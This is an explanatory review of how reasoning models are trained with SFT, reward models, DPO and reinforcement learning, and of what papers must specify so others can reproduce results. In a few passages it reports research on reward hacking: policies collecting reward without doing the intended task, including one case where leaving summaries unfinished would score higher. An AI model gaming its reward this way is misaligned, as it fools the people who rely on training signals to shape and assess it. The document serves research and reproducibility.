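# Reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning in reasoning-model training: what papers must specify for reproduction

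## How reasoning models are trained and what reproducing a result means

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made such models widely known. Developers train a reasoning model in stages, each with its own data, training signal and many settings. Anyone who wants to check a published result has to know what happened at every stage and decide what would count as reproducing it.

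### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network with random initial weights learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy.

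Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer prompts. The objective is almost the same as in pretraining, to make each next token more probable, but the training text is a curated set of prompts with good answers. For a reasoning model, those answers include full reasoning traces.

Preference tuning uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person or a judging model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, producing a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which is a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no preferences. The model samples answers to problems, a program called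 a verifier checks them against a known solution or a set of tests, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

The division of data among training stages has changed considerably. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, followed by a small stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts.

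DeepSeek made that last stage the centre of the work. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company first ran reinforcement learning on the base model with no SFT at all, rewarding only a correct final answer and the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. It was also hard to read and mixed languages within a single chain of thought. For R1 proper, DeepSeek built a longer pipeline:

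1. SFT on a "cold-start" set of reasoning traces, which R1-Zero had sampled and which human annotators and another DeepSeek model had made readable.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. A second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek chose these by rejection sampling, which means sampling many answers and keeping the ones that pass a check.
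4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for general requests.

Even for a pipeline this well known, accounts of the ingredients differ. DeepSeek writes of "thousands" of cold-start examples, Lambert of more than 100,000.

### Pipelines in late 2026

Reinforcement learning has since grown from a finishing touch into the largest expense in some runs. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts it at about 5% of pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, counted in GPU-hours, and at more than 1.7 times pretraining for Beam, an open-weight model that the American lab Reflection released in autumn 2026. (GPU-hours flatter reinforcement learning somewhat, because its processors spend much of their time sampling text.)

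Many developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or conversation, and then merge the specialists into one model. The usual merging method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash report was the first to document its modern form. A single general model, the student, writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt acts as the teacher. The teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each position in the student's answer, and the loss pulls the student's probabilities towards them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this step used more than ten teachers and entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) only two, one for reasoning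 and agentic tasks and one for conversation and safety.

Training recipes that share this name differ. Motif 3 compares student and teacher only on the token the student sampled. DeepSeek compares them over the whole vocabulary, on the grounds that the single-token estimate gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) skips distillation and merges the experts' weights directly. Its reason for training the experts separately is that in mixed training one domain can improve quickly at the expense of others, and a failure in one can spread.

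### What the methods have in common

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy during training, including its chain of thought. The reward is the number that a reward model or verifier assigns to the rollout. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, often the average reward for the same prompt. If 4 of 16 rollouts solve a problem, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

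The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two models, it is the average of log(p/q) over answers sampled from the first model, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to each answer. It is zero when the models assign the same probability to every answer, and its value generally depends on which model comes first.

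With these terms, the common objective fits on one line. In the notation of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, training looks for the weights that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

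Here θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt from the training set 𝒟, y for an answer, π_θ for the policy, r(x, y) for the reward and 𝔼 for an average. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, and β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty on the policy's divergence from it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that gives the right answer 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8 and a KL divergence of 0.19. With β = 1, its objective is 0.8 − 0.19 = 0.61. This policy is too far from the reference model, because the best policy gives the right answer 73% of the time and has an objective of 0.62. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. DeepSeek used β = 0.001 for R1 and also replaced the reference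 model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so readers can't tell much from β alone about how far that model could move from its starting point.

RLHF, RLVR and DPO all train the policy towards preferred answers while limiting how far it drifts from where it started. They differ in where the preference comes from and in whether the policy generates new answers during training.

| | RLHF | RLVR | DPO |
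|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Reward model learned from preference pairs | Verifier | The preference pairs themselves |
| New answers during training | Yes | Yes | No, in the standard form |
| Limit on drift | KL penalty, usually with clipped updates | Clipped updates, often with a KL penalty | Reference model and β inside the loss |

The last column needs care because iterative versions of DPO sample new answers between rounds. The statement "We used DPO" therefore doesn't specify whose answers the policy learned from. Wang and colleagues write SFT in the same form as the other methods, with each method raising or lowering the log-probability of tokens by some coefficient. For SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token of the demonstration. For rejection sampling, it is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and for reinforcement learning, it depends on the reward and the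 drift. On this view, a method's name stands for a data source, a coefficient and a way of keeping updates stable, and a paper has to specify all three.

On-policy distillation fits the formula if the reward is removed and the teacher replaces the reference model. Motif 3's developers turned off the verifier's grading for this step and dropped the usual reference term, and Solar Open 2's entire objective for this step is the divergence from the teacher. Rewards therefore influence the final model only through the specialist teachers, so a report that describes the final stage in detail but says little about how the specialists were trained leaves out the rewards.

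### Rerun, reimplementation, replication

Machine learning researchers use "reproducible" to mean several different things. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* and sorted them into eight distinct concerns. In their scheme, a result is replicable if another team gets it with different code, different data or both. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), written by the organisers of a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, uses "replicable" for results obtained with new data and the same analytical tools. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) has three clearer levels: same implementation and same data, new implementation and same data, and new implementation and new data. These correspond to the plain words rerun, reimplementation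 and replication.

A rerun means running the released code again. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking (a policy collecting reward without doing the intended task), released its code, raw results and the scripts that produce every figure. Its reinforcement learning stage produces bit-identical weights and metrics when rerun from an archived base checkpoint on the same machine and code revision. A run from scratch reproduces the reported effects and conclusions, but not every digit. An exact rerun therefore needs the same code revision, configuration, data, starting weights and random seeds, as well as the same software and hardware, because floating-point arithmetic varies between machines. Run logs cannot replace these, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which matched all 37 of one model's peak scores to stored records, states that this does not establish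 that every past run can be reproduced exactly.

A rerun also repeats any mistakes in the code, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out. Hardly anyone can attempt a rerun for the largest models. Beam's reinforcement learning, for example, used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks.

Reimplementation means rebuilding a method from its description. Reflection did this with multi-teacher distillation, which it built on top of its own reinforcement learning system. The idea was public, but its one-line formula left several choices to the engineers. The student keeps changing while its rollouts are in progress, and they used the current version's probabilities in the loss. They cut off the least likely tokens during sampling but kept the full vocabulary in the loss, since cutting the teacher's distribution could make the divergence infinite. They averaged the loss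 over all trainable tokens in the batch, where another team might have averaged within each answer first. A reimplementer needs such decisions in writing, along with the data and the starting model. Reflection used its own data and models, so its scores neither confirm nor refute DeepSeek's; a strict reimplementation would have used DeepSeek's data and models. The work is slow, which may be why large efforts are rare. Raff and colleagues cite one from 2019 that attempted 255 papers.

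Replication means testing whether the finding holds in a new setting. For example, developers first applied the Tülu 3 recipe to Llama 3.1 and then, successfully by Lambert's account, to the OLMo 2 and SmolLM models. Lambert worked on both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so SmolLM is the more independent test. Someone attempting a replication doesn't need the original seeds and hardware, but does need a precise claim about which component is supposed to help, by how much, compared with what, and for which kinds of model and task. Without that, a failure in the new setting doesn't contradict any specific claim.

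### Why a final score does not identify a cause

DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate checkpoints of its pipeline as well as for the finished model.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold-start SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
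| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero, a separate model trained without SFT, came within two points of R1's 79.8 on AIME and beat R1 by more than nine points on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. This suggests that R1's mathematical ability did not depend on the whole pipeline. Most of the gain from the final stage was on AlpacaEval, where a judging model compares answers to everyday requests.

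The intermediate scores narrow down the cause of a gain but don't isolate it. DeepSeek's final stage added general prompts and learned reward models and lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, so the 25-point rise on AlpacaEval can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The 1.7-point rise on AIME may be random variation. When *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one configuration with two random seeds, the results differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. At the run-to-run spread that *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured, confirming a two-point gain would take about 99 seeds.

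Comparisons of a single component can also mislead. DeepSeek compared two reinforcement learning algorithms on a mathematics task: PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains an extra network to estimate a baseline, and its own GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which uses the average reward of several answers as the baseline. PPO did considerably worse when λ, one of its settings, was at the common default of 0.95, but came close to GRPO when λ was 1.0. Most of GRPO's apparent advantage came from leaving PPO's λ untuned. Raff and colleagues report the same pattern in metric learning, where researchers had changed network layers and optimisers along with the method they were proposing, which made the method's gains look misleadingly large.

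Merging specialists can also create or remove gains. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a new merging recipe recovered 97.0% of the average improvement of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the strongest earlier method. Beam's merged student scored lower than its agentic teacher on one software-engineering benchmark, DeepSWE (40.2 against 43.4), and higher on another, SWE-Bench Pro (67.1 against 62.2). Neither student score measures how good the teacher's reinforcement learning was.

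To attribute a gain to one component, a paper must compare two sets of runs that differ only in that component, with equal tuning effort and enough seeds to distinguish the gain from noise. For each stage of the training pipeline, it must also report the starting checkpoint, the data and reward used, and the scores before and after the stage. If the final model is distilled from specialist models, the paper must report the same details for each specialist.

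## Specifying the starting model and the training prompts

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it samples itself. A reward can make the model use an existing way of solving problems more often, but it can't reinforce an answer the model never samples. Two starting models therefore learn from different answers even with the same reward, optimiser and prompts, and a method that raises one model's score by twenty points may not raise the other's at all.

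### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the best-known demonstration. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra mathematical pretraining, on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems. The runs sampled 16 answers per prompt, used no KL penalty and differed only in the reward rule. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

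| Which answers get a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer that puts something in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

Training on a single problem with its correct answer raised the score by 26.0 points. The team then trained eight other models with the same five rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the reward was informative. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, uninformative rewards helped less on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, with changes of −0.4 to 4.5 points.

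A new reward that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points has therefore not outperformed random rewards. Anyone who proposes a new reward needs to run a control with random rewards and test the new reward on a second model family.

### Habits, clipping and leaked problems

Shao and colleagues found that 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code before any reinforcement learning, although the model could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even with random rewards. Without any training, forcing the model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, but doing the same with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lowered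 its score by 21.6. Code use is only part of the explanation, however. When the team withheld the reward from answers with Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding answers that matched wrong labels worked as well as before on MATH-500.

On average, a random reward should not strengthen any habit, because a correct answer is as likely as a wrong one to get a positive advantage. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening to clipping, which cuts off the update for a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling. With their limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024. A token at 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, which is above any possible probability, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising. Without clipping, their runs did not improve on average, though a few seeds did.

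Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with the same model and training data. Unclipped runs often improved, and clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. They copied the original settings but took the training prompt from the software library verl, and it is unknown whether that difference affected the results.

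Chen and colleagues think random rewards help models that already solve most of the training prompts, because these models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded. Llama models without this training had got worse under random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained from random rewards on easier prompts, did not gain on harder ones from past AIME exams.

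A simpler explanation is that the test problems leaked into Qwen's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, Qwen's rate was zero. The team then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced unstable and at best marginal gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers through which, it argues, training with spurious rewards switches Qwen models from reasoning to recall.

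The leak is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that the leak caused the gains. Long calculations with many decimal places differ from MATH-500 problems in more than their novelty, and the model may have lacked a useful approach to them. Chen and colleagues' Llama result doesn't rule out a leak either, since they report signs of contamination in both the base model and the teacher that supplied its traces.

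The newest test, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), avoids leaked problems by using synthetic word problems. It compares two public checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One comes from the end of pretraining and the other from five billion tokens into mid-training, a stage of next-token training on more selected data. Both were trained on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

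| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Start | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Since the answers and rewards were identical, the number of accidentally rewarded mistakes can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Leaked answers can't explain gains on freshly generated problems either. But the best scores are far above the means, so a typical run gained much less than the run that scored 80.0%. A study with one or two seeds could therefore report either a large effect or none.

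Contamination probably explains much of what happened with Qwen on MATH-500, but not all of it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, calls the question open and notes that the competing studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

### What earlier training makes possible

A model's score before reinforcement learning does not reliably predict its score afterward. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

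Researchers need to control all of a model's earlier training data to find out which of it matters. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They measured pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts is right, and counted an attempt as right only if its intermediate steps were also right.

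Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. On problems within the pretraining range, it made the first attempt more reliable but did not change pass@128. Transfer to a new setting for the same arithmetic, such as a school instead of a zoo, failed when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. When 1% of the data used the new setting, in only the simplest problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 60%. Splitting a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

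Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a compatible result with an artificial grammar of symbol replacements. Their pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by combining single replacements into longer shortcuts. Whether these shortcuts emerged depended on how pretraining had organised the single replacements, as well as on whether the model had seen them.

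Both studies use toy tasks, and their thresholds won't apply to a model trained on trillions of tokens. The 1% result is still a problem for anyone writing up a run, because few developers of open-weight models disclose their data mixture in enough detail to show whether a skill made up 1% or 0.1% of it.

### The chat template

A chat template is the fixed text around a prompt, including markers for the speaker, a system prompt and often an instruction about the format of the answer. Base models can be very sensitive to it. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five templates before training. It scored 49.4% with its default template and 68.8% with a paragraph of lorem ipsum, which is meaningless filler text. This 19.4-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from training with random rewards. Better formatting explains little of it, since the share of answers the grading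 program could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much better without a template, and that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored its no-template performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such understated baselines and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original with ordinary prompting.

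The template also affects what the model learns. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens and rewarded the answers at random. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%.

A paper should print the complete text that reaches the model, because the template can add a system prompt that doesn't appear in the code. The Qwen2.5-Math template, for example, inserts a default system prompt when the conversation has none.

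### Choosing and filtering prompts

Most teams start from a public collection of problems and remove some of them. Deduplication matters because a problem that appears three times gets three times the weight. Decontamination removes training prompts that overlap with the test set, usually by searching for shared runs of words. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and removing training prompts doesn't help if the starting model saw the test problems in pretraining. Testing on problems newer than the model is a better safeguard. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), for example, tests Qwen2.5-7B on competitions from 2025 and 2026.

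The next step is usually to filter the prompts by pass rate, the share of attempts at a prompt that succeed. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group from the answer's own reward. If all 16 answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The reward then leaves the model unchanged, although a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls it towards the reference model. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives that this form gives a prompt with pass rate p between 0 and 1 a weight of √(p(1−p)).

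Suppose a team filters prompts with model A, keeps those that A solves sometimes but not always, and publishes the list. A second team then trains a stronger model, B, on that list.

| Prompt | A solves | Weight for A | Filter made with A | B solves | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 16 | 0 | Drops it | 8 of 16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 of 16 | 0.43 | Keeps it | 12 of 16 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | Keeps it | 16 of 16 | 0 |

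B learns nothing from one prompt on the list, and the prompt it would have learned most from is missing. The list becomes a similarly poor match for A once A improves enough to solve prompt 3 every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing prompts that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within several, and selecting again during training. That amounts to a curriculum, a planned change in prompt difficulty over a run, and reproducing it requires the schedule as well as the list.

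The number of attempts used to estimate a pass rate also matters. A model that solves a prompt 10% of the time has a 19% chance of failing all 16 attempts if it gets 16, and a 66% chance of failing all four if it gets four, so a filter based on four attempts would discard most such prompts as impossible.

A good pass rate can also come from guessing. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, which gives the question the same weight as prompt 2 has for A. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports generally smaller and noisier gains on multiple-choice mathematics than on open questions for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, though the model gained 5.28 points on one multiple-choice set and only 2.70 on one open set.

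Training on more prompts that produce both right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee a better model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter on Qwen3-1.7B. Over six seeds, accuracy was one percentage point higher with the filter than with ordinary GRPO (p = 0.033). Over eighteen new seeds, the filter raised the share of groups with both right and wrong answers from 38% to 51%, but the accuracy gain disappeared.

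### What to state

For the starting model and the prompts, a paper should give:

- the exact checkpoint and its revision identifier, since "Qwen2.5-7B" could mean the base or the instruction-tuned model;
- the earlier training data, above all any mid-training, reasoning traces or previous reinforcement learning, with a plain statement of what the developer has not disclosed;
- the full template, including the system prompt, for both training and testing;
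- the final list of prompts, with their source and version, the rules for deduplication and decontamination, and the order or schedule of training;
- the filter's thresholds, the model that produced the pass rates, the number of attempts per prompt, the sampling settings, and when the team repeated the filtering, if it did.

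## Specifying a learned reward model

When no program can check a quality, such as whether an apology letter is tactful, developers train the policy on scores from a learned reward model. Two reward models with the same accuracy can push a policy towards opposite behaviours. A reward model's scores depend on the preference pairs, the network it started from, and several conventions for reading and rescaling its output.

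### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models are language models with a new final layer, or head, that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Their training uses a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength s, and competitor 1 beats competitor 2 with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). For answers, the strength is the exponential of the score r, so the score itself can take any value. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the strength of the chosen answer y_c gives its probability of beating the rejected answer y_r:

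$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Training should make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss |
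|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the answers to a prompt score 0.2 and −0.8, adding 5 to both leaves the difference at 1 and the loss at 0.31. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 on a request for a poem need not mean the same as a score of 3 on a tax question.

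The loss depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. Once a model ranks all its training pairs correctly, stretching the scores always lowers the loss further, so their spread depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the noise in the labels. Researchers usually measure quality by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. Shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change this accuracy.

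In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, training each size of reward model with four random seeds. Across seeds, the 2.8-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 66.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a mean score of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have zero points several units apart.

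### Combining the score with other rewards

If the learned score is the only reward, GRPO's usual normalisation within each group removes both problems, but they return when the reward has a second term. Suppose a correct answer has a learned score of 2.0, a wrong answer has 3.5, and a verifier adds 1 for correctness. The wrong answer gets the higher total reward, 3.5 against 3.0. If the developers divide the learned scores by 2 before adding the verifier's reward, the correct answer gets the higher total, 2.0 against 1.75.

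The objective also includes a KL penalty, weighted by β. Doubling every reward score changes the balance between the two terms as much as halving β does, so unless the algorithm rescales rewards first, β is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores.

The reward model's offset matters when code gives some answers a fixed reward. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary that did not finish with the end-of-text token. Like OpenAI, they shifted the reward model so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The fixed −1 is below that average, but it can still be higher than the score of a finished summary. In one example they print, their largest reward model scored a finished summary at −3.4, so a policy producing such summaries would have received a higher reward by not finishing.

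Teams normalise reward scores in different ways. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation of scores on a fixed set of answers from the starting policies. Huang and colleagues also tried dividing by the standard deviation of each training minibatch, so the unit changed from batch to batch. This shortened the summaries and lowered their win rate, though the difference in win rate largely disappeared among summaries of similar length.

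A paper that averages several reward models must specify each one with the same care. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate each model's offset and scale on data used for neither training nor evaluation. They warn that converting scores to ranks is not enough to make them safe to add.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for general requests is a plain sum of the learned score, a format reward and a reward for keeping to one language. The relative effect of a formatting mistake therefore depends on the spread of the learned score. To reproduce such a sum, a reader needs the offset and divisor applied to the learned score, the answers used to compute them, any clipping and the weight of each term.

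### The preference pairs

DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1. For helpfulness, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order because judges tend to favour one position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. This produced 66,000 pairs, none of them on reasoning questions. For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and trained the model on single answers instead of pairs. The two models' scores need not be on the same scale, because each prompt uses only one of the models and GRPO normalises rewards among the answers to each prompt.

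The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. A team can discard ties, pick a winner at random, or train towards a 50% preference, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. DeepSeek's filter discards close calls, so its model was trained on few pairs of about equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests how models handle ties with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

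Length is another common source of bias. DeepSeek kept chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset, but balanced data may not be enough to prevent this bias. In Wang and colleagues' data, the shorter answer was preferred in 55.6% of pairs, yet one policy's answers still grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training.

The source of the preference pairs affects which flaws a reward model can detect. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoint separately on two public collections. The model trained on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o scored 74.3 on detecting factual errors and 71.3 on detecting off-topic answers. The model trained on 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection scored 62.9 on factual errors and 93.7 on off-topic answers.

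Even carefully collected human labels are hard to use without documentation. OpenAI's summarisation data includes a confidence value for each judgment, and Huang and colleagues were puzzled that their models were most accurate at both the lowest and the highest values. The values run from 1 to 9 with no 5, so they probably measure how strongly the annotator favoured one summary over the other, not how sure the annotator was. Accuracy also varied by annotation batch, from 50.8% to 77.1% for the smallest model. A paper that reports a single accuracy figure therefore needs to describe the pairs used to measure it.

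### The network and the text it scores

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same data from different starting checkpoints. The model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 64.9 on their benchmark. One built on the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, which descends from the same base model, scored 68.2, and one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. The description "a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B" could apply to all three, so it doesn't identify the starting checkpoint.

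The standard advice has long been to train for one epoch to avoid overfitting. In their runs, the best number of epochs depended on the learning rate. At 3×10⁻⁶, scores after one, two and three epochs were 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9. At 2×10⁻⁵, they fell from 55.6 to 52.9 and then to 49.8.

Some details can be recovered only from the code. OpenAI's summarisation paper gives the standard deviation of the reward head's initial weights as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the network, but Huang and colleagues found 1/√(d + 1) in the code. For a width of 2,048, the second value is about 45 times the first.

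The reward model outputs a score at every token of an answer, but training normally fits only one of these scores. For a summary that ends "leave me alone?", Huang and colleagues report scores of −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. The last of these is used as the summary's score, and reading it one token too early would lower it by 0.41.

Their code locates the position to score by finding the first padding token (filler that brings all answers in a batch to equal length) and stepping back by one. This works only if the padding and end-of-text tokens are different, but many training scripts use one token for both. SFT then treats the end-of-text token as padding and ignores it, so the model may never learn to stop, in which case its answers have no valid position to score.

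For a reasoning model, the paper must also state whether the reward model's input includes the chain of thought. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Its safety reward model scores the entire response, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning too. Even when only the summary is scored, the reward still affects how the chain of thought is trained, since GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all its tokens.

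DeepSeek gives more detail than most, reporting a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 6×10⁻⁶, one epoch, and a limit of 8,192 tokens in training but none in scoring. However, the formula for the helpfulness reward takes two answers as inputs, although GRPO needs a reward for each rollout. It is therefore unclear whether the model scores each answer alone or against another answer. A reimplementer must know this and, if there is a second answer, which one to use.

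### Over-optimisation

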